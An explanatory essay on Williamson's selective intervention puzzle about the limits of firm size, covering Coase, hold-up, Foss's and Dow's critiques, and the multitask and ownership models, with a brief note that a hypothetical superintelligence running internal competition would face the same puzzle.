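# Williamson's selective intervention puzzle and internal competition in a superintelligence

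## Why one firm does not run the whole economy

The selective intervention puzzle is about what limits the size of firms. The economist Oliver Williamson gave the best-known version in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), where he asked why one large firm cannot do everything that a group of small firms does, and more. A large firm could buy the small ones, let them run as before, and override them only when this raises total value, a policy economists call selective intervention. If owners could follow this policy, a merger would never lose anything and would usually gain something, so firms would merge until one company ran the whole economy. No market economy looks like that, so something in the reasoning must be wrong, and economists have disagreed for decades about what it is.

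Anyone who owns many competing parts, not just a company, faces a version of this puzzle. A superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans) would face it too if it tried to run a competition among parts of itself.

### Coase's question

Williamson's puzzle grew out of an older one, which the British economist Ronald Coase encountered in 1931 as a student at the London School of Economics. His teacher Arnold Plant taught that competition, acting through prices, did all the coordinating an economy needed. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled being bothered that businesses paid managers to coordinate, which made little sense if prices already did the job. Lenin had also said that the Russian economy would run as one big factory. Many Western economists thought that impossible, yet managers in the West planned what went on inside factories,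 some of them extremely large.

Coase had an answer by the summer of 1932, when he was 21. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) starts from the observation that instructions mostly take the place of prices inside a firm. A worker changes departments because a boss orders it, not because the other department pays more. As an exception, Coase mentioned that the sections of a department store might bid against each other for floor space. This is a small internal market, an arrangement in which units under one owner compete, trade or bid for resources at internal prices.

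Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract for each exchange, inspect what they get, and settle disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. Employment replaces a long series of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This suits work whose details nobody can foresee, because the employer can fill them in later.

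Firms save on the cost of using markets, so Coase asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. He suggested that organising an extra transaction may cost more as a firm grows, and that the person in charge may make more mistakes about where people and materials are most useful. A large firm may also have to pay more for what it uses, he added, because small firms have other attractions for the people who supply them.

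Coase concluded from this that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it. Suppose each purchase on the market costs $10 in searching and haggling, while the first transaction inside the firm costs $4 to organise and each further one costs $2 more than the last. The firm takes in three transactions, breaks even on the fourth, and buys the rest. Anything that slows the rise in internal costs makes firms bigger. Coase's examples were the telephone and the telegraph, which made it cheaper to direct work at a distance.

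The rule is hard to dispute, but it is of little use without some way to measure the costs on each side, and Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, regrets that Coase offered so little guidance on this. Coase did see that even if some transactions suit markets better than management, however small the firm, a single firm could still own everything that the price system does not handle. Such transactions would explain why markets exist, but not why there is more than one firm. Only costs that rise with a firm's size can therefore explain why there are many firms, and Coase said little about why those costs should rise.

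### Specific assets and hold-up

Economists made faster progress on the benefits of merging. Much of it came from the idea of asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. A railway spur that serves one mine is highly specific, while a lorry is hardly specific at all because its owner can drive it to another customer.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to show what can go wrong. The press owner installs the machine for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the investment takes another $4,000. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim to be short of money and cut the payment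 to a little over $3,500, and the owner still does better by accepting than by switching. The publisher thus gains almost $2,000 a day at the owner's expense. If no one else wanted to use the press at that location, the owner's only alternative would be to move it elsewhere, for the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and the publisher could cut the payment by almost $3,000.

The press owner can also take advantage of the newspaper. A newspaper that cannot print tomorrow's edition is in serious trouble, so the press owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money.

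This is called hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment specific to the relationship. Benjamin Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) used that term for what the 1978 paper had called the appropriation of quasi-rents. The damage goes beyond who gets the $2,000, because people who expect hold-up protect themselves in wasteful ways. They choose less specialised equipment, keep larger stocks, or pay for standby machines they would not otherwise want.

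A contract gives only limited protection. Klein and colleagues accept that businesses rarely go to court and mostly keep their word because they want future business. But no contract can list every contingency, and poor quality can be hard to prove. A press owner can credibly threaten to remove the machine even if doing so would be illegal, because the newspaper would suffer long before a judge ruled. As more money comes to depend on the relationship, contracts get more expensive to write and enforce, and at some point it is cheaper for one party to own both sides.

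Klein and colleagues illustrate the prediction with oil. Several wells lie along a pipeline that leads to a cluster of refineries, and the refineries have no other crude oil at a comparable cost. If a separate company owns the pipeline, it can pay the well owners as little as the bare cost of pumping the oil, and it can charge the refineries as much as they would have to pay elsewhere. Anticipating this, the owners of the wells and the refineries will want to own the pipeline too. Both groups need a share, since refineries that owned the pipeline alone could still underpay the well owners. Klein and colleagues reported that oil companies often owned pipelines this way, through a joint company in which each held shares roughly in proportion to the oil it shipped. A tanker, however, can carry anyone's oil, so refiners have little to fear from its owner and little need to buy it. Crémer teaches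 a version of this with one well in the desert and another by the sea, and reports that 90% of graduate students understand it immediately.

The tankers also show a limit of this theory, since a refiner has no reason either to buy them or to avoid buying them. Klein and colleagues assumed that the cost of running things inside a firm does not depend on how specific the assets are. That assumption let them predict which activities a firm would take over first, but not why it would ever stop. As Crémer puts it, hold-up identifies one of Coase's marginal benefits but not the marginal costs.

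The evidence has the same gap. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, counted more than 800 empirical tests of this line of theory by 2006 and called them broadly supportive. But a theory can correctly predict which activities firms bring inside without explaining what firms lose by doing so.

### The two-step argument

Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplier and lets the supplier's manager run it as before, with the same freedom and rewards. Williamson calls this replication, and if it works, the merged firm does no worse than the two separate firms did. The owner then makes one exception, which is to override the supplier when, and only when, it expects a net gain from coordinating the two businesses. The merged firm now sometimes does better than the separate firms did.

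Let V be the value that the two firms create when they are separate, and let G be the change in value that an order from a common owner would cause. G depends on circumstances and may be negative most of the time. But an owner who gives the order only when G is positive ends up with V + max(G, 0), which is never less than V. If there is any chance of a useful order, the merged firm is worth more on average than the two separate firms. The gain can be trivial, as in Crémer's examples of a shared stationery supplier and a shared parking lot.

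The same reasoning applies when the two firms are not supplier and customer, and Williamson extended it to mergers between rivals and between unrelated businesses. He also quoted a version from the economist Tracy Lewis, who argued that an established firm can always use a new input as a newcomer would, and can usually do better by coordinating it with what it already owns. Applying the argument again to the merged firm and another firm, and so on, would put everything in one company.

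That conclusion is false. Antitrust law blocks some mergers, but if the argument were sound, public policy would be the only thing preventing monopoly in every industry, which is very hard to believe. So at least one step in the argument must be wrong.

It is hard to explain why one firm does not run the whole economy, because the obvious explanations fail. One is economies of scale. An outside supplier may have lower costs because it serves many customers, but a firm that buys the supplier can tell it to keep serving them, although Williamson admits that rivals may not want to buy from a company their competitor owns. Another explanation is the limits of the human mind. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that nobody could adequately manage a business of indefinite size in an uncertain world. Williamson replied that joining two firms adds no uncertainty to the world, and that head office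 can leave each decision with whoever made it before.

Williamson also had to give up an answer of his own. In 1967 he had blamed the limits of firms on "control loss", an idea he took from experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn a drawing of an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. Reports and orders that pass through many layers of management should be distorted in the same way, and bigger firms have more layers. But this argument assumes that head office manages everything. If it leaves its units alone most of the time, most of those messages need not be sent.

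Any solution therefore has to show either that a large firm cannot copy small ones or that its owner cannot limit intervention to cases where it helps. In *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, Foss (2006) objects that Williamson's phrase "impossibility of selective intervention" conflates the two, when much of Williamson's reasoning is about copying.

### A dozen firms or a dozen divisions

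In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares two scenarios. In the one he calls Firms, a dozen separate public companies each have their own chief executive, board and investors. Each company publishes accounts and bases its chief executive's pay partly on how the company performs.

In the scenario he calls Divisions, the same dozen units belong to one large firm, and the people who would have been chief executives are division managers. As far as possible, the firm collects the same accounting data on each division and pays each manager on the same terms. It also issues tracking stocks, shares whose returns follow the results of a single division, so that investors can still invest in one division alone. The firm's chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone.

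In theory, Divisions should match Firms and occasionally beat it. Yet Hanson interprets data on company profits as showing that the largest firms would usually do better if they split up. The puzzle is why they don't reorganise along the lines of Divisions instead.

Hanson put this to another economist, Arnold Kling, who suggested several explanations. Chief executives may overrate their own judgement compared with decentralised decisions. People who enjoy status games and security may tend to choose large firms, while those who like novelty and risk may choose small ones. A decentralised company may also have no good way to control the risks a single unit takes, as happened at the insurer AIG. Hanson found these ideas thoughtful but not fully satisfying, and sorted the possible answers into two kinds.

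According to the "can't" answers, a large firm cannot make its divisions enough like separate firms, however hard it tries, because they cannot duplicate a separate firm's accounts, investor scrutiny or managers' incentives. For example, perhaps outsiders will never respect a division manager as much as a chief executive, so the best candidates turn the job down.

According to "won't" answers, Divisions is possible, but few chief executives would choose it. Most refuse to give their division managers the figures, autonomy, investors or incentives they would have in separate firms.

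Hanson leans towards "won't". In the Divisions scenario, the person at the top has little to do and should plausibly earn less than the division managers, which is awkward for someone who outranks and appoints them. A firm that needs an active chief executive should also pay more for one, so whenever it is unclear how much management a firm needs, its chief executive has a reason to look busy.

This seems true of executives, but it is not a complete explanation. Shareholders could in principle pay an executive well not to intervene. If large firms run this way earned more, investors would have a strong motive to build them. Hanson concedes that the obstacles do not sound insurmountable, and suggests that perhaps nobody has overcome them yet.

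There is some evidence for "can't", though it is thin. Peter Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, points to Blue Moon, a beer sold as a small-batch craft product but made by Molson Coors, then the third-largest brewer in North America. Blue Moon's marketers went to great lengths to hide this. Klein's other example is the restaurant chain Chipotle, which McDonald's once controlled. He infers that customers do not believe a corporate parent can leave a small subsidiary alone. That may be right, but customers might also just dislike big companies, which would hurt sales even if the parent never interfered.

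Which kind of answer is right matters a good deal if the owner is a superintelligence. One with no salary to justify and no rank to protect would lack the reasons Hanson gives for meddling, but it would still face any limits on how well a division can copy an independent firm.

The two kinds of answer can also turn into each other. Suppose a chief executive has the power to interfere, would use it, and cannot give it up. Division managers who know this will act differently from independent owners from the start, for instance by putting less work into improvements that head office may later take credit for. The divisions then can't match separate firms because head office won't stay out. Williamson's own solution is of this sort, since it rests on promises that an owner cannot make binding.

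## Williamson's answer and its critics

In chapter 6 of his 1985 book, Williamson imagines a merger under favorable conditions and looks for what goes wrong. A manufacturer buys a supplier from its owner-manager, who stays on to run it as a division. The two sides agree on a price for the supplier's machines and a formula for the transfer price, which is the price at which the firm credits one unit for supplying another. The manager will keep whatever the division earns after its costs, including charges for maintaining and replacing the machines. Everything else goes on as before, except that the manager must accept any change the buyer asks for or lose the job.

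Economists call this manager's pay a high-powered incentive, meaning one that leaves a person or unit with most of the gain or loss they cause. A salary is a low-powered incentive because it changes little with the division's performance. The merged firm thus seems to have copied the market's rewards and also gained the right to step in without haggling over each change.

Williamson's argument is about suppliers whose value lies in their machines, because the duty to obey is effective only in that case. If the value lies in the skills of the staff, they can keep bargaining after the sale, because nobody can run the business without them. Williamson calls an order to such people a "King Canute provision", after the king who in legend commanded the tide to stop.

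### When the owner becomes a manager

The former owner, now the division's manager, no longer bears the cost of worn-out machines. Running them harder saves labour, and putting off maintenance raises this year's earnings, which the manager keeps. The repair bill falls on the buyer and on whoever manages the division next. The firm charges the division for wear, but actual wear is costly to measure, so the charge won't reflect how the manager treats the machines. Williamson expects the manager to wear the machines out and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

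The buyer can set maintenance rules and send inspectors, but nobody had to pay for inspectors when the person using the machines also owned them. Concern for reputation also restrains some managers, but less when the gains are large and they can put the money out of reach, such as in the Swiss bank accounts Williamson mentions.

The manager has as much to fear from the buyer. Suppose the division supplies 1,000 parts a year at a transfer price of $12 and a cost of $10, so that the manager earns $2,000. No formula can cover every future change in wages or materials, so the firm has to reset the price periodically. If it lowers the price to $11, the manager's earnings fall by half. If the accountants then charge the division another dollar per part for the firm's overheads, the manager earns nothing. A guarantee of continued employment would not prevent this, because the manager can lose the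 earnings while keeping the job.

An independent supplier could refuse the new price and use its machines for something else, but the firm can reassign a division manager who refuses. If other firms sell the same part, their price is a guide to the right transfer price. But there is no market price to show how much overhead or depreciation a division should be charged, so Williamson thinks the accounts can be manipulated even when the goods are standard. A seller who foresees this will demand the full value of the business up front and put little trust in promises about later earnings.

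Even an honest owner has this problem. Proving that nobody has manipulated the accounts is very costly, so managers will suspect manipulation whether or not it happens, and their incentives will weaken.

### What the owner's promise is worth

Suppose an improvement would cost the manager 40 in effort and save the division 100. The owner has promised to let the manager keep the whole saving, but can later take a share f of it by adjusting the accounts. The manager then keeps 100(1 − f), and the effort is worthwhile only if

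100(1 − f) > 40, which means f < 0.6.

If f is zero, the manager makes a net gain of 60. If f is 0.7, the manager spends 40 to keep 30 and would have done better to do nothing.

The manager must decide whether to make the effort before learning f, so the decision depends on what the manager expects f to be. By the time the owner chooses f, the manager has already made the effort, and the firm has the saving of 100 whatever the owner does. An owner who thinks only about this one saving will take all of it. A manager who expects this makes no effort, and the firm misses an improvement worth 60 after the cost of the effort.

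The owner loses as well. If it could have bound itself to an f of 0.3, each side would have gained 30. Economists call this commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one may later prefer not to take. A promise that f will be zero affects the manager's effort only if the manager believes it.

Managers with mild distrust will still make some improvements, but not those with thinner margins. An effort that costs c and saves s is worthwhile only if the manager expects f, the fraction of the saving lost, to be below 1 − c/s. A manager who expects to lose half of every saving will make an effort that costs 40 and saves 100, but not one that costs 60 and saves 100, even though the firm would gain from both.

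Williamson takes a real case from the economist Branko Horvat. A computer centre in a socialist enterprise could not cover its costs, so the enterprise offered the centre's members a modest share of any improvement on previous years. The centre's new manager was exceptionally capable, and results improved enormously. The enterprise's council then cancelled the scheme, explaining that it had not known the centre could do so well and could not let the centre's members earn more than everyone else. The centre went back to losing money. Because the manager had also changed, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the bonus, but the council broke its promise when keeping it became expensive.

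An owner can end up taking a large share without being greedy. The buying division may have suggested the improvement and will ask for credit. An independent supplier could ignore such a request from a customer, but inside a firm it sounds reasonable, and large differences in pay between neighbouring divisions cause resentment. Similarly, when a project fails, an independent supplier bears the loss, while a division asks for relief and usually gets it because it took on the project at a colleague's request.

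Firms did reward employees' ideas, but with less than an independent inventor could hope to earn. Williamson quotes a 1984 *Wall Street Journal* report that Eastman Kodak had paid employees $3.6 million in a year for suggestions that it estimated had saved $16 million. Employees received about 22 cents per dollar saved, which corresponds to an f of about 0.78. That may be plenty for an idea that occurs to someone on the job, but it would not cover the effort that costs 40.

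### Suppliers run by salaried managers

The argument so far applies to owners who sell their own businesses, but many companies have scattered shareholders and salaried managers. Their shareholders already avoid giving managers market-style rewards, because the managers might wear out the machines and might not trust the accounts. Buying such a company seems to sacrifice nothing, so the original puzzle still applies to these companies.

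Williamson replies that salaried managers' pay depends on results more than it seems to, because it tends to follow reported earnings after a delay. Once the firms merge, the buying division probably has more influence over the accounts, so the reported earnings are biased against the supplier's managers.

A merger also changes who gets promoted. An independent supplier promotes people who stand up for it in dealings with customers. After the merger the customer is a colleague, and conciliatory people are more likely to be promoted. The firm could tell the division's managers that they will never get a job at head office, but they may not believe it and may well resent it. Those managers could also still get in the way of other people's promotions.

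Shareholders also oversee a merged firm differently. They tend to step in when results fall below some threshold, but after a merger they mostly see figures for the whole firm, so they can miss one weak division.

Williamson admits that these effects are more speculative, and probably weaker, than those in the owner-manager case. A merger may even help, for example by opening up jobs to managers who had no prospect of promotion. This weakens his argument, because any firm that tried to take over the economy would mostly be buying companies of this kind. If buying them does little harm, some other drawback must explain why no firm has bought them all.

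### The costs of bureaucracy

Williamson looks for those other costs in the habits of large organisations, starting with the urge to manage. Managers overestimate their ability to handle complicated problems, even after being proved wrong repeatedly. Some also interfere so that they can use the firm's resources for their own aims. Williamson's remedy is that a firm that knows it will meddle should turn down any merger that promises only small gains. He compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens.

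Another problem is that head office tends to be lenient towards its own divisions. When an independent supplier's costs rise unexpectedly, it usually has to absorb the increase, and the threat of ruin can produce extraordinary effort. A division can instead explain the increase to head office, which is better placed than an outsider to judge whether the explanation is true. But people who know that a good excuse will save them don't try as hard.

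Fairness also makes insiders harder to dismiss. A firm can drop an outside supplier of standard parts at the first sign of trouble and people will blame bad luck, but if it closes a division, they take this as a judgement on the staff and expect a proper inquiry. A firm has good reason to work through problems with a division that has specialised equipment and would be hard to replace. Other divisions then expect the same patience, even if the firm could easily buy their products from outside suppliers.

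The remaining cost on Williamson's list is internal politics. Managers who work together trade favours, which helps them cooperate but can go beyond what is good for the firm. They also tend to prefer the firm's own suppliers. Williamson describes how an in-house factory with no future can survive because its managers ask for one replacement machine at a time. Each machine seems worth buying, since the rest of the factory is already there, and nobody asks whether the factory should exist. Its managers are unlikely to raise the question, because even a guarantee of another job would not protect their status. Economists later analysed the costs of lobbying inside firms as "influence costs".

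Williamson did not measure any of these problems, though they are familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation. He called the literature on bureaucratic failure underdeveloped and offered a conjecture, saying he would be surprised if the main limits on vertical integration lay elsewhere. Much of his list also depends on human concerns such as status, dignity and returning favours, so it would apply less to an organisation whose parts lacked them.

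### Why firms settle for weaker incentives

Williamson concludes that a merged firm will abandon market-style rewards and pay the division's manager mainly a salary, with regular audits. A salaried manager gains less from neglecting the machines and loses less when the transfer price changes, but also has less reason to look for savings.

Some New England manufacturers had tried to keep the stronger rewards. Around 1900 they provided contractors with floor space, machines and materials, and paid them a negotiated price for each finished piece. The contractors hired and supervised their own workers. According to Williamson, the contractors neglected the equipment and held back improvements in production methods until they had renewed their contracts. Owners who thought a contractor was earning too much tried to get some of the money back at the next renewal. Williamson presumes that these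 problems are why the system died out.

The case fits Williamson's theory closely, but other changes in manufacturing could also have ended the system. Williamson himself calls his examples merely suggestive, including that of the staff who left Houston Oil after the conglomerate Tenneco bought it.

Weaker incentives also have an advantage, according to a 2012 handbook chapter by Steven Tadelis and Williamson. Managers accept changes more readily when their pay does not depend on their own unit's earnings, so firms keep incentives weak deliberately. Markets combine strong incentives with weak central control, and firms do the opposite. Selective intervention would combine strong incentives with strong control, which is a "recipe for conflict" because each division would resist any order that cut into its earnings.

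Markets cannot simply copy firms either. A buyer can offer an independent supplier a cost-plus contract, which reimburses its costs and adds a fee, so that the supplier has little reason to resist changes. But the supplier can then spend the buyer's money on equipment and training that help it win other customers. Its staff also have good reason to hide this from the buyer's auditors, because their company's profits depend on it. Inside a firm, innocent employees may lose their jobs along with the guilty if costs rise too far, so they are more likely to tell auditors where to look.

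Common ownership therefore makes coordination easier but weakens individual effort. This tradeoff is worthwhile when two businesses have invested heavily in equipment that suits only each other, but not when they trade standard goods, since either could easily find another partner. Coase had looked for costs that rise as a firm grows, but Williamson's costs arise from any change to common ownership, even between two small firms. If these costs are large enough, businesses with little to coordinate should stay under separate owners, and a giant firm would lose value by absorbing them.

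### Foss's objections

Foss complains that much of Williamson's reasoning is about copying small firms, and the neglected machines are an example. The manager would neglect them even if head office never gave an order. The neglect shows that a merger changes incentives, but not that an owner does damage by intervening to produce a net gain.

Foss allows that the promises Williamson lists at the end of the chapter come closer. Owners promise to set transfer prices and keep accounts responsibly, to reward innovation in full, and to leave promotion prospects unchanged. Intervention can do harm by breaking promises like these. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss (2011) states the claim more modestly. He writes that intervention can obviously produce a net gain, but that a firm cannot keep growing this way because problems of commitment and enforcement eventually use up the gains.

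Tadelis and Williamson partly answer the objection in their chapter. They break the proposed merger into four promises. The buyer promises to let the supplier keep its earnings, to intervene only when it expects a net gain, and to share that gain honestly. The supplier promises to take care of the machines. None of these promises enforces itself. The buyer can misreport conditions and claim that an order is a necessary adjustment when it only shifts profits to the buyer. A manager who can't tell the difference has to be wary of every order, so the mere right to intervene can weaken effort, even if the buyer uses it well.

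I think Foss is right about the wording, but his distinction does not make selective intervention workable. It does affect what would be needed to make it work. If an owner could prove that it would never misuse its authority, the manager would no longer fear losing the saving of 100, but the machines would still need inspectors.

Foss also doubts that promises between firms are always more reliable than promises within them. Williamson often writes as if they are, because outsiders such as courts can enforce a contract between companies, while nobody enforces a promise that head office makes to a division. Foss answers that in countries without a stable rule of law, a common owner may be more reliable, so we should expect a lot of vertical integration there.

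That limits where Williamson's answer applies, though he thought the parties to business agreements usually settle disputes themselves rather than in court. In his account, an independent supplier's main protection is that it can take its machines and leave. It still needs a legal system that recognises its ownership of them, so Foss's point holds where property rights are weak.

Courts also stay out of disputes within firms for a good reason. Tadelis and Williamson point out that head office could not coordinate its divisions if unhappy managers could appeal to a judge. But without outside enforcement, head office's promises to those managers are weak.

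### Dow and the abuse of authority

The economist Gregory Dow made a related point in a debate with Williamson in 1987. Williamson assumes that people will take advantage of one another when they can, and sees a manager's authority as a way to contain this opportunism. But managers can be opportunistic too, and authority gives them more opportunities. If opportunism counts against trading in markets, it should count equally against giving someone authority.

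Dow (2021), in *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me*, traces the debate to a disagreement about worker-controlled firms. Williamson thought such firms were rare because they were inefficient, while Dow thought market failures might be the reason. The disagreement bears on the puzzle because the rarity of an arrangement, whether worker control or a giant firm that leaves its divisions alone, does not prove that it works badly.

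Chapter 6 does describe a good deal of abuse by owners, since the owner manipulates the transfer price. Dow's criticism therefore has more force against Williamson's case for mergers than against his account of their limits. Williamson's general defence was that every arrangement has flaws, and that a flaw matters to the choice between them only if the alternative is less flawed. This standard is fair, but applying it requires some idea of how often owners abuse their authority and how often trading partners hold each other up. Williamson gives too few examples to establish either frequency.

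In *More on Selective Intervention*, a later post in the newsletter Notes from Strategy Scholar, Foss mentions that owners can be restrained by unions, concern for reputation, and steep hierarchies that keep top managers from knowing much about what happens below. But managers who know too little to meddle will also miss chances to help, and Foss's work with colleagues suggests that well-behaved headquarters usually have to give up some opportunities to create value. An owner restrained in this way does not achieve the ideal of intervening whenever it helps.

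### When only some of the work is measurable

Firms might also choose weak incentives even if everyone kept their promises. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the fact that most jobs consist of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They mention proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a test.

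In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay is w = αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed amount. The worker divides effort between tasks, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on another. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, an assumption missing from most earlier models.

Suppose a manager willingly works ten hours a day for a fixed salary. The first five hours spent on production are worth $20 each to the firm, and any further hours are worth $5 each. The first five hours spent on maintenance each preserve $15 of the machines' value, and further hours add nothing. Because the salary is fixed, the manager has no reason to prefer either task and will follow an instruction to split the day evenly, which is worth $100 + $75 = $175 to the firm.

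Now the firm adds a small bonus for output, which it can count, but none for maintenance, which it can't measure. Every hour moved to production increases the manager's pay, so the manager spends the whole day on production, and the day is worth $100 + $25 = $125. If the manager also works four extra hours because of the bonus, the total is still only $145. The firm does better with no bonus, even though output is easy to measure and the manager responds to money.

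The result is different if the manager owns the machines. An owner loses money by neglecting them and may even be too careful with them, so the contract needs a strong reward for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive Williamson's pattern of strong incentives in markets and weak ones in firms without assuming specific assets or broken promises.

In real jobs, a tiny bonus will rarely make someone abandon maintenance completely. That extreme result depends on assuming that an hour of one task is a perfect substitute for an hour of another. When Holmstrom and Milgrom describe effort more generally, they find that employees may get some bonus, though always a smaller one than independent contractors get.

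Critics point to studies of electronics companies by Erin Anderson, one of them with David Schmittlein. The best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff in a district, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Most measures of specific investment, such as specialised training, did not help to predict it. This is awkward for Williamson's theory, which treats specific investment as the most important factor.

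Evidence from the fast-food industry is less decisive because both theories predict it. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants did much the same job but typically had no explicit bonus.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Making the owner's promises binding would lead to the improvement that saves 100, but the firm still would not know how well the manager was looking after the machines. The firm needs better measurement or a different division of work to address that. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weaker ones. A firm could pay one person by output and another a salary to maintain the machines, but this works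 less well if the wear depends mainly on how the first person runs them.

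## Models of ownership and information

Williamson explained his answer in words, and other economists tried to model it mathematically. The models differ in what a merger changes. In some it transfers control of machines, and in others it opens the supplier's accounts to the buyer. But Crémer argues that in every successful solution to the puzzle, the owner still has decisions to make after signing the contract, and a merger changes what the owner will decide.

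In older models, the owner could only offer a contract, such as $10 for each finished part, and the worker then decided how hard to work. In these models a merged firm could copy two separate ones, since the same terms would produce the same behaviour.

Crémer recalls that he first understood what was missing through a 1997 paper on auditing by Fahad Khalil. The contract in Khalil's model gives an owner the right to audit a firm, but nothing can oblige the owner to use it. An owner who could count on the firm's honesty would skip the audit to save its cost, and the firm could then safely lie. So the contract has to give the owner a reason to audit and the firm a reason to be honest.

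A merger can affect the owner's later decisions in two ways. It may make new actions possible, such as altering the supplier's accounts, or it may change what the owner gains from actions that were already possible. *Vertical Integration* (Crémer, 2025), a translation of a guide for managers that Crémer wrote in 1995, gives a simple example. A customer who gets poor service from an outside supplier may look for another one. A customer who owns the supplier also cares about its profits, and may spend time and money improving it instead. The supplier's staff expect this and adjust their behaviour, so telling them to carry on as if they were independent doesn't work.

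### Ownership as bargaining power

The best-known model of this kind is in Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They complained that earlier writers had not explained why a self-interested supplier would behave better after becoming an equally self-interested employee. Their explanation starts from residual control rights, the rights to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. For example, if a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

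Events in the model happen in this order:

1. Two managers sign a contract. It can settle who owns which assets and how much one manager pays the other, but nothing else.
2. Each manager invests in the relationship, for example by putting effort into setting up a well-run plant. Each can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it in court.
3. It becomes clear what needs deciding. A power station next to a coal mine might discover that ash in the coal is a problem for its boiler.
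4. The managers bargain over the decision. If they cannot agree, the owner of each asset decides how to use it.

Grossman and Hart assume that this bargaining costs nothing and that the managers split the gains equally. The managers therefore always reach the best decision available at that point. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig cleaner coal. But if the cleaner coal would cost the mine more than it saves the power station, the mine's manager will pay the station's manager not to give that order. Ownership affects who pays whom, and the managers consider this when deciding how much to invest.

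Suppose, for example, that an investment of x costs a manager x²/2 and adds x to the joint value of the two businesses. The total gain, x − x²/2, is largest when x = 1, where it equals 0.5.

A manager who owns nothing can't realise any of this value without the other side, so bargaining leaves the manager with x/2. The manager then chooses x = 0.5 to maximise x/2 − x²/2, and the joint surplus is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. This is the hold-up problem again, since the manager pays the whole cost but gets half the benefit.

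Now suppose the manager owns the asset and could realise 0.6 of each unit of value alone. If the talks failed, the manager would have 0.6x. Agreement adds 0.4x, of which the manager gets half, for a total of 0.8x. The manager chooses x = 0.8, and the surplus rises to 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. The talks never fail in this model, but the manager invests more because the manager would keep 0.6x if they did.

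Giving the asset to one manager takes it away from the other. If the other manager can also invest on the same terms, losing the asset reduces that manager's investment from 0.8 to 0.5. The investment falls further, to 0.2, if the improvement is built into the machines, so that their owner could realise 0.6 of its value without the manager's help. Only the remaining 0.4 then depends on the manager's cooperation, and the manager gets half of that, or 0.2 of each unit.

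| Manager's position | Manager's share of each unit | Investment | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Owns the asset | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Owns nothing, but the value depends on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Owns nothing, and the owner can realise 0.6 alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If the managers of two separate firms each own their assets and each invest 0.8, together they create a surplus of 0.96. If one manager then buys the other's firm, the seller's investment falls to 0.5 or lower. Even if the buyer's investment rose to 1, the total surplus would be at most 0.875 (0.5 from the buyer and 0.375 from the seller), so the merger reduces the surplus even though the owner never gives a harmful order.

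The owner can't solve this problem by promising to intervene only when it helps. Residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could describe in advance, so no enforceable contract can limit how the owner uses those rights.

Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when its own manager's investment matters much more than the other manager's. Even then a merger can do harm, because the owner may invest too much. For example, a power station's manager who can order the purest coal regardless of the cost to the mine may put too much effort into plans that depend on it. If both managers' investments matter, separate ownership gives each of them a moderate incentive, which can be better than giving one a strong incentive and the other a weak one.

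The model also implies that unrelated businesses should have separate owners. When each firm's decisions about its own assets hardly affect the other firm, separate ownership is close to the best possible result. A common owner would gain little from controlling the second firm, but could still demand payment for using that control sensibly. The second firm's manager would expect this and invest less. A giant firm that kept buying unrelated companies would therefore weaken their managers' incentives for almost no benefit.

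### How far the ownership model reaches

The results depend heavily on what the managers invest and how much that investment matters. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, show this with a buyer and a seller who may want to change a product's design. The change is worth 20 or 40 to the buyer and costs the seller 10 or 30, and each side can make its better figure more likely through effort. If the firms are separate, each side gets half of any gain, both make some effort, and the expected surplus is about 5.6. If the buyer owns both firms, the seller's manager gains nothing from lower costs and so makes no effort, and the expected surplus falls to 2.5.

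If the seller's high cost is 11 instead of 30, the seller's effort can save only 1. Little is then lost if the seller stops making an effort after a merger, while the buyer works harder because it keeps the whole benefit. Merging now produces a surplus of 19, compared with about 16.5 for separate firms. Merging is also better in Holmstrom and Tirole's original example if the investments are the owner's money instead of the manager's effort. An employee doesn't mind spending the owner's money, so the merged firm can make the best investment on both sides. A merger therefore does damage only when it discourages a contribution that the manager alone can make and the owner can't pay for.

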